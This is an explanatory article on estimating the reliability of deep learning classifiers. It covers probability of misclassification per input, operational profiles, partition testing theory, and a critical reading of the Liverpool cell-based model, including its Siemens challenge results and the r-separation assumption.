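# Reliability assessment of deep learning classifiers from local robustness and operational profiles

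## Failure per demand, operational profiles and testing by partition

Assessing the reliability of a deep learning classifier means estimating how often it will give a wrong label in use. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as labelling a camera image "red light" or a medical scan "tumour". A deep learning classifier does this with a neural network, which learns from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Engineers now put such networks into cars, underwater vehicles and medical systems, where a wrong label can hurt somebody. The accuracy figure usually reported for a classifier describes its performance on one collection of test data. Deciding whether a device is safe enough requires an estimate of how often the classifier makes errors under the conditions of actual use, and a statement of how far to trust that estimate.

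Zhao, Huang and colleagues, a group centred on the University of Liverpool, proposed a method for producing that figure in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). They divided the input space into small regions called cells, estimated the classifier's error rate in each cell, and weighted the cells by how often inputs fall in them during operation. The method is a reliability assessment model, meaning a statistical model that uses evidence from testing or verification to estimate or bound the failure probability. It takes its measure of failure from reliability engineering for conventional software and its cells from a branch of software testing. Theorists in that branch debated in the 1980s and 1990s whether dividing the input space helps, and their answers bear on how much can be expected of a cell-by-cell model.

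### Demands and the operational profile

The basic unit is the demand, which is one input that the classifier must handle in operation. The term comes from protection systems, which act only when needed. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In that example, a demand is a set of circumstances, visible in the sensor readings, in which the software must shut the reactor down and keep it safe. The figure of interest is the probability of failure on demand. For a robot that recognises objects, a demand might be a single camera image.

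Some demands occur far more often than others. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gives a systematic method for developing an operational profile, a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In a telephone product example from Musa (1999), answered voice calls to a customer without a pager make up 0.18 of all operations, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15. The probabilities of all the operations add up to 1.

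An image classifier's operational profile is a probability distribution over every image that the camera could deliver, and nobody can write that down item by item. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) use a point-by-point profile in their theory of testing ordinary programs, but concede that it is far too detailed to obtain in many applications and that even a crude approximation takes developers considerable effort.

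Given a profile, Zhao and colleagues define the classifier's version of probability of failure on demand. They name it the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi, and write it as $\lambda$:

$$\lambda = \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs and $Op(x)$ is the operational profile. The indicator $I(x)$ is 1 if the classifier mislabels $x$ and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up the profile over only the inputs the classifier mislabels. The result, pmi, is the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input drawn from the profile.

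In an invented example, a warehouse robot meets pallets in 70% of its demands, people in 25% and forklifts in 5%, and it mislabels them 0.1%, 0.4% and 2% of the time, respectively. Its pmi is 0.0007 + 0.0010 + 0.0010, or 0.0027. If the same robot moves to a loading yard where pallets make up 40% of demands, people 20% and forklifts 40%, its pmi rises to 0.0092, although the network is unchanged. A test set with equal numbers of each object would give an error rate of 0.0083, which is wrong for both sites. The pmi therefore depends on both the classifier and its use, and a figure quoted without its operational profile is incomplete.

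*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses pmi in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure (the top event) back through logic gates to the failures of single components (the basic events). A misclassification can be a basic event, with pmi as its probability. Suppose an underwater vehicle hits an obstacle only if the classifier mislabels it and a sonar alarm also fails. If pmi is 1 in 1,000 and the alarm fails 1 time in 100, the collision probability is 1 in 100,000 per obstacle, provided the two failures are independent. Silt in the water could make them dependent. Engineers also work backwards from a collision target to the pmi it requires. If the vehicle may hit at most one obstacle in a million, the classifier needs a pmi of at most 1 in 10,000 with the same alarm.

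Multiplying pmi by the frequency of demands gives the rate at which errors occur. A classifier that handles 20 demands an hour with a pmi of 0.001 will err about once in 50 hours. For a safety calculation, Dong and colleagues would count only the errors that affect safety. Labelling a red light green is critical, for example, while labelling a green light red mostly causes delay. It is up to regulators to decide how low the top event's probability should be. Dong and colleagues found no commonly acknowledged practice for systems with learned components, and thought comparison with average human performance was the most promising approach.

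### The price of a clean test record

The direct way to support a claim about pmi is operational testing, which means drawing demands at random from the operational profile, running the classifier on them and counting the errors. If the system has to be very reliable, testers hope to see no errors.

Let $p$ be the true failure probability and let the tests be independent. One test passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ tests in a row pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the claim is that $p$ lies below some target $p_0$. If the claim is false, a clean run of $n$ tests has probability at most $(1-p_0)^n$. For 95% confidence the tester makes $n$ large enough to push that probability down to 0.05:

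$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

For a target of 1 in 1,000, the fraction is −2.99573 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 tests. For 1 in 10,000, it is 29,955.8, so the tester needs 29,956. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean tests needed is three divided by the target, so a target ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests.

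At 99% confidence the same formula gives 4,603 demands for 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright give this figure for a reactor case in which the parties settled on a round 5,000 demands from a simulator. If one demand fails and testing continues, the total needed rises to 6,636. In practice a regulator will insist on a repair first, and the test might then restart from zero. Littlewood and Wright object that restarting discards evidence of the failure, and that any system, however poor, will eventually pass if it can repeat the test often enough. They switch to a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior distribution over $p$ and updates it with each result. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of $p$ as equally plausible beforehand, a failure on the 1,000th demand raises the requirement to 5,635 further failure-free demands after the repair. A failure on the first demand raises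 it to 6,634. The calculation assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, which is optimistic for a neural network because retraining can change its output for any input.

Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, had already given Bayesian formulas for tests without failures, which combine random test results with prior assumptions and information about the input distribution. *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure*, a later treatment of Miller's model, also covers the correction needed when the test distribution differs from the distribution in use. An estimate of the failure probability $p$ differs from a bound on it. Under Littlewood and Wright's uniform prior, the mean of $p$ after $n$ tests without failure is $1/(n+2)$. After 2,995 such tests, the estimate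 is therefore about 1 in 3,000, while the 95% bound is 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating the bound as the true value. Being 99% sure that $p$ is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it lies anywhere between 0.001 and 1, and the bound does not show where.

The independence assumption is the other weak point. Littlewood and Wright call it an idealisation, though a reasonable one for a reactor, whose demands lie far apart in time. Consecutive frames from a robot's camera are close together, so a network that misreads a sign in one frame will probably misread it in the next. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) propose including the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation, and derive conservative bounds for the case of no observed failures.

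Zhao and colleagues say plain operational testing suits deep learning badly because errors are rare in a good classifier and the space of possible images is enormous. The formula above accounts for the rarity of errors but not for the size of the input space, so 2,995 tests without a failure support the same claim for points in a square as for megapixel photographs. The hard part in practice is collecting thousands of independent demands that represent real use and having someone label each one correctly.

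### Robustness and astuteness

Each operational test covers a single input. Research on the weaknesses of neural networks has produced evidence about whole neighbourhoods of inputs, and the Liverpool model is designed to use that evidence.

The usual neighbourhood is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a given distance of a central input. Zhao and colleagues measure distance by the largest change to any single coordinate. For a photograph of a stop sign with pixel values between 0 and 1, the norm ball of radius 0.02 contains every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than 0.02. A person would see the same stop sign in all of them. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it is close to one the classifier gets right. If the network labels the photograph correctly but labels another image in the ball as a speed limit sign, that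 image is an adversarial example.

A classifier is robust in a small region if it gives the same label throughout. One can treat this as a yes-or-no property, which a formal verifier proves or an adversarial example refutes. Dong and colleagues prefer a probability, on two grounds. Once a single adversarial example has turned up, the yes-or-no answer gives no idea of how robust the network is. And practical applications tolerate some level of risk, so the share of bad inputs is what an assessor needs. For a region $\eta$ and a label $y$ they define the robustness of a model $M$ as

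$$R_M(\eta, y) = \int_{x \in \eta} I\{M(x) = y\}\; Op(x \mid x \in \eta)\, dx$$

where $Op(x \mid x \in \eta)$ is the operational profile restricted to the region and rescaled to add up to 1. The result is the probability that an input from the region receives the label $y$.

This definition does not require $y$ to be correct. A classifier that answers "dog" to every input is perfectly robust, as both Liverpool papers point out, but useless. Reliability requires astuteness, which is robustness with $y$ set to the true label. If a tester draws 1,000 inputs from the region around the stop sign and the network classifies 990 of them as stop signs, the estimated astuteness is 0.99. The remaining 0.01 is the estimated probability that an input from this region is misclassified. When the region is a cell of the model, this is the cell failure probability, which the original papers call unastuteness.

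Testing within small regions is attractive mainly because it reduces labelling. If every input in a region has the same correct label, one labelled photograph yields as many labelled tests as the computer has time to run. But a thousand tests generated from one photograph of a stop sign all concern that sign under nearly the same conditions, so they cannot stand in for a thousand independent demands. To draw a conclusion about pmi from such tests, an assessor has to cover the input space with these regions and assign each a cell weight, the probability that an operational input falls in it.

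### Does dividing the input space help?

Partition testing splits the inputs into classes and runs at least one test in each. Software testers compare it with random testing, which draws the same number of tests from the whole input space, regardless of class.

Partition testing needs only one test per class if all inputs in a class behave alike. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) showed that with perfectly uniform classes, passing a complete set of tests proves the program correct. They found this discouraging because a tester who could construct such classes would already have to know where the program is wrong. Formal verification of a norm ball comes closer to the ideal than anything available in 1990. It can establish uniform behaviour across a tiny region, but the result counts towards reliability only if the verified label is also the true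 one. Without a proof, a class may mix successes and failures, so the tester still has to sample from it.

Hamlet and Taylor compare random and partition testing by the probability of revealing at least one failure. For $n$ random tests with overall failure rate $\theta$, this probability is $1-(1-\theta)^n$. For partition testing with $n_i$ tests in class $i$, where the failure rate is $\theta_i$, it is $1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$.

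In a simple example, operational inputs fall equally often into two cells. The classifier never fails in the first and fails on 2% of inputs in the second, so the overall failure rate is 1%. The tester can run at most 100 tests.

| How the 100 tests fall | Calculation | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random over both cells | $1-0.99^{100}$ | 0.634 |
| 50 in each cell | $1-0.98^{50}$ | 0.636 |
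| All 100 in the faulty cell | $1-0.98^{100}$ | 0.867 |
| Only 10 in the faulty cell | $1-0.98^{10}$ | 0.183 |

Splitting the tests evenly across the cells gains two thousandths over ignoring the cells. Concentrating the tests on the faulty cell gains a lot, but concentrating them on the wrong cell loses far more than an even split can gain. Partitioning helps when the cells reflect where the failures are and the tester allocates tests accordingly.

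The small gain from the even split follows from a general result. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, examined which conditions make partition testing efficient. According to Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995), in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*, they proved that it beats random testing when all classes have the same size and receive the same number of tests. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended the result to classes of unequal size, as long as each class receives tests in proportion to its size. If class $i$ has probability $w_i$ and receives $n w_i$ tests, partition testing misses every failure with probability $\left[\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{w_i}\right]^n$. The bracket is a weighted geometric mean, which never exceeds the weighted arithmetic mean $\sum_i w_i(1-\theta_i) = 1-\theta$.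 So partition testing with proportional allocation never does worse than random testing, and it does equally well if all the classes have the same failure rate. The theorem does not determine how large the advantage is.

Simulations suggest that partition testing's advantage is usually modest. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, opened the debate by reporting that random testing, then widely regarded as the worst way to test a program, may often be more cost effective than partition testing. Their set-up looked favourable to partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor report that the simulated programs had 25 or 50 classes, with one test per class. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all of its inputs and otherwise failed on less than 4.9% of them. When Hamlet and Taylor reran the 25-class version, partition testing found at least one failure with probability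 0.68, against 0.58 for random testing. About 32 random tests would match 25 partitioned ones, so random testing is the better choice if devising the classes takes more effort than running about seven extra tests.

Hamlet and Taylor then varied nearly every parameter of the model, including the share of failure-prone classes, the number of classes and how uniform the classes were. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing under all these changes. The gap widened when they made failure-prone classes less likely to receive a random input, reaching 0.71 for partition testing against 0.48 for random testing in one run. They concluded that partitioning has an advantage only because it samples more heavily where failures can occur, and that uniform behaviour within classes, which Duran and Ntafos had thought the important factor, hardly matters in practice.

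They also considered a partition into equally likely classes, with one test in each and all the failures in a single class. Partition testing then noticeably outperforms random testing only when the number of classes approaches the inverse of the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, random testing is 98% as effective as partition testing with 50 classes and 63% as effective with 1,000. For a highly reliable classifier, a partition would have to be very fine to show this kind of benefit, and every piece would need a test.

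*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) makes a systematic comparison that favours partition testing, and it rejects as incorrect some of the earlier conclusions that partition testing is inefficient. Proportional allocation is safe, as Chen and Yu's result implies, and good information about likely failures is valuable, as Hamlet and Taylor insist. The question that remains open is how often testers have such information.

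### Finding failures and measuring reliability

All of these comparisons score a method by its chance of finding at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues thought this was the wrong score because people test for two different purposes. Debug testing probes a program for faults so that developers can remove them. Operational testing, which Dong and colleagues call assessment testing, samples from the operational profile to measure the program's reliability.

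Frankl and colleagues compared operational testing, which draws inputs from the operational profile, with debug testing, in which testers choose inputs they suspect will fail. They asked which method leaves the program more reliable after developers repair every failure the tests expose. In the simplest case, the program has one failure region, a set of failing inputs that a single repair removes. An operational input falls in this region with probability $q$, and a debug test does so with probability $d$. After $T$ tests, the expected failure probability is $q(1-q)^T$ with operational testing and $q(1-d)^T$ with debug testing, so debug testing leaves the program more reliable exactly when $d$ exceeds $q$.

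When a program has several failure regions, a testing method can be better at finding failures but worse at improving reliability. In one of their examples, inputs in operation fall in a large failure region 1% of the time and in each of five small ones 0.1% of the time. The goal is to reduce the total failure probability from 0.015 to 0.010 with six tests. A debug tester with good instincts has an even chance of hitting each small region, but only a 1% chance of hitting the large one. This tester finds at least one failure with probability 0.97, but reaches the goal with probability only 0.04. Six operational tests find a failure with probability only 0.09, but reach the goal slightly more often, with probability 0.06. Similarly, finding adversarial examples and retraining on them may improve reliability little if the examples lie in regions that seldom occur in operation.

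Debug testing may still be the better way to improve a program that already fails very rarely, since operational tests would then almost never expose a failure. But Frankl and colleagues argue that debug testing cannot demonstrate the reliability it has achieved. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that it takes about 4.6 million operational tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million demands. One test without a failure in each of 100 classes supports, at best, a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 25, and choosing the classes well does not make up the difference.

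The two-cell example shows the conflict. Suppose all 100 tests pass, and the assessor knows that demands fall in both cells equally often but not which cell is faulty. Random testing then gives a 95% upper bound of 3.0% on the overall failure probability, and so does the 50/50 split. With 90 tests in one cell and 10 in the other, the bound is 12.9%. With all 100 tests in one cell, the best allocation for catching the fault, the bound is 51.5%, because half of all demands fall in the untested cell, which might fail every time. The Liverpool model is an assessment method in this sense, since it sums the cell failure probabilities weighted by operational use. If the assessor has no evidence about a cell that is used in operation, the sum has to include a guess for that cell.

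## The four-step model, run on a two-dimensional example

The Liverpool group's model gets its evidence about each cell by running the classifier on computer-generated inputs from that cell. The group started from a framework that relied on formal verification and left part of the input space without evidence.

### From verified intervals to cells

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) sets out how engineers could argue that a neural network is safe enough for a critical system. Its main measure is the generalisation error, the network's error rate over all possible inputs rather than over its training data. The paper weights each input by the operational profile, which makes the generalisation error the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand.

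A one-dimensional example showed how verification could bound this error. Inputs lie along a line, all equally likely, and a verifier proves that the network gives a single label throughout an interval around each data point. If the intervals cover 97% of the line, an input falls outside them with probability 0.03, so the error rate is at most 0.03 even if the network mislabels everything in the gaps. The argument assumes that the verifier has no bugs, that every input in an interval has the same true label as the data point at its centre, and that the network labels each data point correctly. The example leaves the last assumption implicit. An assessor who is 90% sure that all three assumptions hold can be 90% confident in the bound.

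Zhao and colleagues intended such a bound as a starting point. They proposed combining it with operational data using conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior distribution consistent with the assessor's limited knowledge and updates it with each result.

In August 2021, Zhao and colleagues presented the cell model at AISafety, a workshop of the IJCAI artificial intelligence conference. According to Zhao's (2021) slides, *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, the paper won a best paper award. The group used sampling to estimate what share of each cell the classifier gets wrong, instead of verifying that an interval contains no errors. The cells covered the whole input space, and the profile came from data. Dong and colleagues then extended the model in a longer journal paper, which added a version for images, trials on robots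 and templates for safety arguments.

Both Liverpool papers credit the partitioning idea to *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020). It covers web services, which are programs that answer requests over the internet, and whose users may not behave as the testers expected. Pietrantuono and colleagues divided the possible requests into classes, multiplied each class's probability by its failure probability and added up the products. If usage shifts, the assessor has to re-estimate only the class probabilities, as long as the mix of requests within each class stays the same.

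The Liverpool group made two changes when adapting this scheme. It learns failure probabilities from artificial inputs, whereas Pietrantuono and colleagues learned the failure probability of each class from real requests. It also treats its cell weights as independent, while Pietrantuono and colleagues described the class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which ensures that they add up to 1.

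### The weighted sum and its assumptions

The central formula follows from the definition of pmi. If $m$ cells cover the input space without overlapping, the integral over all inputs is the sum of the integrals over the cells:

$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \int_{c_i} I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

$Op_i$ is the weight of cell $c_i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the cell's failure probability, which is one minus its astuteness. The last step uses only the rule that the probability of two events both happening is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first.

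The formula is therefore exact for any partition, and with a single cell it reduces to pmi. Small cells are needed only because the assessor must know the correct label of every generated input, and can hope to know it only close to a labelled input. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, still writes failure probability as a sum weighted by the operational profile. The paper places classifiers third in a sequence of five estimation problems that runs from coin tosses to language models.

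The assessor introduces error by using estimates in place of the true weights and failure probabilities. Dong and colleagues obtain these estimates in four steps, which rely on six assumptions.

| Step | What the assessor does | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | Divides the input space into cells smaller than the separation distance $r$ | Inputs of different true classes keep a minimum distance apart, and the existing data are sufficient to estimate it |
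| Weight | Estimates the probability that an operational input falls in each cell | The existing data are a random sample from the operational profile |
| Evaluate | Decides each cell's correct label and estimates how often the classifier departs from it | All inputs in a cell smaller than $r$ share one true label; the classifier beats random guessing in every cell; all inputs within a cell are equally likely |
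| Combine | Multiplies each weight by its failure probability, adds up the products and computes an upper bound | The unknown weights and failure probabilities are all independent |

Dong and colleagues acknowledge the model's weak points. Developers often balance training data across categories so that the classifier learns each one well, and such data do not follow the operational profile. Beating random guessing in every cell is a strong requirement if the classifier performs very badly in some regions. Independence is hard to justify in practice, and they assume it mainly to keep the mathematics tractable. Pietrantuono and colleagues had already noted that treating all requests in a class as equally likely is convenient but may be wrong, and they avoided doing so. The assumption is more plausible for a tiny cell, whose inputs may differ only by noise, than for a whole class of requests.

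The confidence figure also changed meaning between 2020 and 2021. In the verification example, it reflected the assessor's doubt about the conditions behind the bound. In the cell model, it covers only the statistical error of the estimates, given that all six assumptions hold. Dong and colleagues' templates for safety arguments turn each assumption into a side-claim that the assessor must justify for the specific application. A 97.5% bound from the model is therefore weaker than it appears, unless the assessor is almost certain of every side-claim.

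Dong and colleagues doubt that any other reliability model for machine-learning software matches the rigour of theirs with weaker assumptions. Plain operational testing needs fewer assumptions but requires many more labelled demands.

### The Siemens challenge, step by step

Both papers demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, Siemens's rail and transport business. The data are labelled points in a unit square, so each input is two numbers between 0 and 1. Participants must train a classifier and then state an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next point, without knowing the distribution that generated the points. Zhao and colleagues counted every mislabelled point as an error, whether or not it would matter for safety.

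*Partition.* The group estimated $r$ at 0.004013 from the distances between points with different labels. It then divided the square into a 250 × 250 grid of 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004, just under this value. Two points in the same cell differ by at most 0.004 in either coordinate, so no cell contains data points of both classes, though new data could change this.

*Weight.* The group estimated the operational profile by kernel density estimation, which requires no labels. This method places a smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps, producing a surface that is high where points are crowded and low where they are scarce. The group set the width of the bumps (the bandwidth) to 0.2 by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-back data. Each cell's weight is the height of the surface at its centre multiplied by its area, 0.000016. Because the bandwidth is 50 times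 the side of a cell, neighbouring cells receive nearly equal weights.

*Evaluate.* A cell that contains data points takes their label as its correct label. For an empty cell, the group ran the classifier on random inputs from the cell and used the majority answer. If later data included points of both classes in one cell, the group would set its failure probability to 1, the most pessimistic value. In every other cell, it drew inputs uniformly at random and recorded the fraction that the classifier labelled incorrectly. This took about 0.04 seconds per cell, or about 42 minutes for the whole square if the cells run one after another. A cube divided into cells of the same width would have 15.6 million cells and take about a week.

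*Combine.* Suppose the estimated profile at the centre of one cell is twice that of a flat profile, and the classifier mislabels 30 of 1,000 inputs drawn from the cell. The cell's weight is 2 × 0.000016, or 0.000032, its failure probability is 0.03, and it adds 0.00000096 to the estimated pmi. The sum over all 62,500 cells was 0.004891, or about one error in 204 inputs. The group then assumed that the result follows a normal distribution and used the estimate and its variance to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the pmi is at most 0.004899.

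### Results on three datasets

The group repeated the exercise on two synthetic datasets, one with sparse training data and one with dense. For the dense dataset, the estimate of $r$ was only 0.002001, so the cells had to be half as wide, giving 250,000 cells in the square.

| Dataset | Test error | Average cell failure probability | Estimated pmi | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
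| Sparse synthetic data | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense synthetic data | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

The average cell failure probability leaves out the operational profile and counts every cell equally:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i$$

If the profile is flat and the cells are equal in size, each of the $m$ cells has weight $1/m$. Substituting $1/m$ for $Op_i$ in the weighted sum gives the average cell failure probability, so for a flat profile the pmi equals this average. On the square, the average is also the share of the total area that the classifier mislabels. For the Siemens data this share is 0.30%, equivalent to about 186 of the 62,500 cells.

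Dividing the estimated pmi by the average shows how much the profile matters. For the Siemens data the ratio is 1.64, so operational inputs land in the mislabelled area 1.64 times as often as evenly spread inputs would. Dong and colleagues explain that the class boundary runs near the middle of the square, where most errors occur and data points are most crowded. For the sparse dataset, which has a relatively flat profile, the ratio is only 1.03.

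It is harder to explain why all three upper bounds lie below the measured test error, which is 3.7 times the bound for the Siemens data, 9.6 times for the sparse data and 1.5 times for the dense data. Zhao and colleagues assume that the existing data follow the operational profile, and they describe ordinary accuracy testing as an estimate of pmi that relies on the same assumption. If the test points also follow the profile, the test error is an unbiased estimate of pmi, and the two methods should agree within sampling error.

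Chance could explain the gap only if the test sets were very small. With 500 test points, for example, the Siemens error rate of 1.8% would mean nine errors. A classifier with a pmi of 0.0049 would make nine or more errors in only about one in 1,000 such test sets.

The published column of variances may actually contain standard deviations. For the Siemens data, Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.002. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which would give a bound of 0.0088, but the published bound is 0.004899. The published bounds make sense if the reported figures are standard deviations, and a spread of a few millionths is plausible when the errors of tens of thousands of independent cells largely cancel out. If the figures really are variances, the bound for the dense data rises to about 0.0080, roughly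 equal to its test error, but the bounds for the other two datasets stay below their test errors.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low figures to the classifier's robustness, which they infer from an average cell failure probability far below the test error. The model draws mainly on robustness evidence, so its results stay close to that average, and the profile then moves the estimate to a point between the average and the test error. They see confirmation in two image datasets with less robust classifiers, where the average cell failure probability is higher than the test error. It was 0.107 against a test error of 0.0235 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 0.238 against 0.0853 on the small photographs of CIFAR10.

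This explains the difference between the average and the estimated pmi, but not the gap between the estimated pmi and the test error. Robustness cannot explain that gap, because pmi counts every error under the profile, and so does the test error if the test points follow the same profile. The uneven profile is not enough to explain it either. For 1.8% of the Siemens inputs to land in 0.30% of the square, the profile would have to be six times as high there as a flat one, but the group's own weights make it only 1.64 times as high. For the sparse data, the profile would have to be ten times as high as a flat one over the mislabelled area, but Dong and colleagues call that profile relatively flat. Either the test points do not follow the estimated profile, or the classifier mislabels a larger part of the square than the cell evaluations found. The published totals alone are not enough to tell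 which.

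## Choosing the cell size: the r-separation assumption

The cell evaluations on the Siemens square would have miscounted errors if some cells contained inputs of two true classes. The model assigns one correct label to each cell and counts every other prediction as an error. Suppose the true boundary between red and green runs through a cell that is 70% red, and the cell is labelled red because its only data point is red. A classifier that follows the boundary exactly predicts green on 30% of the cell, so its estimated failure probability is 0.30 although it makes no mistakes. A classifier that predicts red throughout the cell gets an estimate of 0, but its true failure probability is 0.30. Mixed cells can raise or lower the estimated pmi, and drawing more inputs from them does not correct the error.

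Zhao and colleagues try to avoid mixed cells by making every cell smaller than the gap between classes. They rely on r-separation, the property that inputs of different true classes lie at least $2r$ apart. If $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of inputs whose true class is $i$, the condition is

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}^{(i)},\; x' \in \mathcal{X}^{(j)}} \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \;\ge\; 2r \quad \text{for all } i \ne j$$

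where distance again means the largest difference in any single coordinate. If a cell's side is shorter than $2r$, any two inputs in it are too close together to belong to different classes, and one labelled data point settles the correct label for the whole cell. The guarantee needs a positive $r$ and a good estimate of it, and the model assumes both.

### Distances between classes in image datasets

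The idea and the main evidence for it come from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). Training methods that make networks more robust usually lower their test accuracy, and some researchers had argued that this trade-off is inevitable. It might be if images of different classes were very close together, so Yang and colleagues measured the distances between them. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label.

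They used four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in nine classes). The usual radius in the table is the norm-ball size they took as typical of robustness experiments. The last two columns are derived from the others.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | $r$ (half the training distance) | $r$ divided by usual radius |
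|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the separation as 3 to 7 times the typical radius. That range uses the full distance between classes, $2r$, and leaves out Restricted ImageNet, where the ratio is 36. Both Liverpool papers repeat "3 to 7 times" as a statement about $r$ itself, but on the same three datasets $r$ is only 1.5 to 3.7 times the typical radius. Balls of the typical radius still fit, with half the margin that the Liverpool papers suggest.

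The figures also depend on removing a few duplicate, mislabelled or noisy images. In SVHN, one image appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and another image is plainly mislabelled. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images to reach the minimum of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed three pairs of duplicates, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. If the duplicates are left in, the smallest distance in both datasets is zero, which makes $r$ zero as well.

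They used separation to prove that a perfectly astute classifier exists, one that gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an input from one class changes by at most $r$, it stays within $r$ of that class and at least $r$ from every other class, because the classes are at least $2r$ apart. The nearest class therefore stays the same (with a tie at worst), and the classifier is correct throughout the ball. The proof shows that giving a whole ball the label of its centre never contradicts the label of any real input, but not that a person would give that label to every image in the ball.

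### Half the distance, or all of it

The symbol $r$ stands for two different quantities in the Liverpool work. For images, Dong and colleagues follow Yang and colleagues in taking $r$ as half the smallest distance between classes, which gives 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10. They evaluate norm balls with radii of 0.300 and 0.100, respectively. For the Siemens square, their $r$ of 0.004013 is the smallest distance itself, and they compare it with the side of a cell, 0.004. They call both the size of a norm ball and the size of a cell a "radius", and explain in a footnote that on the square this means the side.

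Either convention keeps the full width of a region below the smallest distance between classes. The MNIST balls are 0.600 wide against a distance of 0.737, the CIFAR-10 balls 0.200 against 0.212, and the Siemens cells 0.004 against 0.004013. Mixing the conventions can give cells of the wrong size. An engineer who read 0.004 as a radius would build cells 0.008 wide, which is enough to hold points from both classes. Halving 0.004013 by mistake would be safe but would quadruple the number of cells.

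*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) proposes testing classifiers on randomly corrupted inputs, with the half-distance $r$ as the size of the corruption. Each dataset then gets its own test radius, and the corrupted points of different classes stay apart. The paper notes that this radius is unrelated to physical knowledge, such as which corruptions are imperceptible. The same is true of the cell size in the Liverpool model, which comes entirely from the spacing of labelled data.

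### What a sample can show about separation

Adding data to a sample can lower its smallest distance but never raise it. If the labels are right, the estimate of $r$ is therefore never too small and usually too large, which makes the cells too large as well. The margins on the square are small. A 0.4% fall in the smallest distance would bring it below the side of the Siemens cells. The smallest distance is 0.004392 in the sparse synthetic dataset and 0.002001 in the dense one, and Dong and colleagues link the lower value to the denser data. Because these are separate datasets, part of the difference may come from how their classes are arranged.

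A positive estimate can also appear when the true value is zero. Imagine a unit square whose left half is red and whose right half is green, with no gap between them, and scatter $n$ points evenly over it. A red point and a green point lie within a distance $s$ of each other only if both are near the boundary and at a similar height. The expected number of such pairs is about

$$n^2 \cdot 2s \cdot \frac{s^2}{2} = n^2 s^3$$

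This equals 1 when $s = n^{-2/3}$, so the closest pair will be roughly that far apart. The distance is about 0.01 for 1,000 points, 0.004 for 4,000, and 0.0025 for 8,000. A few thousand points from touching classes would therefore produce an estimate close to the 0.004013 for the Siemens data, so that number alone is not evidence of a gap between the classes.

Yang and colleagues' test sets are only a weak check on this. In all four datasets, the test images came no closer to another class than the training images did, but that could happen even if more data would keep lowering the minimum distance between classes. MNIST's 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images make about 1.8 billion pairs within the training set and 0.6 billion between the two sets, so the closest pair would lie within the training set three times out of four. The chance of seeing no fall in the minimum in any of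 the four datasets would still be about 0.29.

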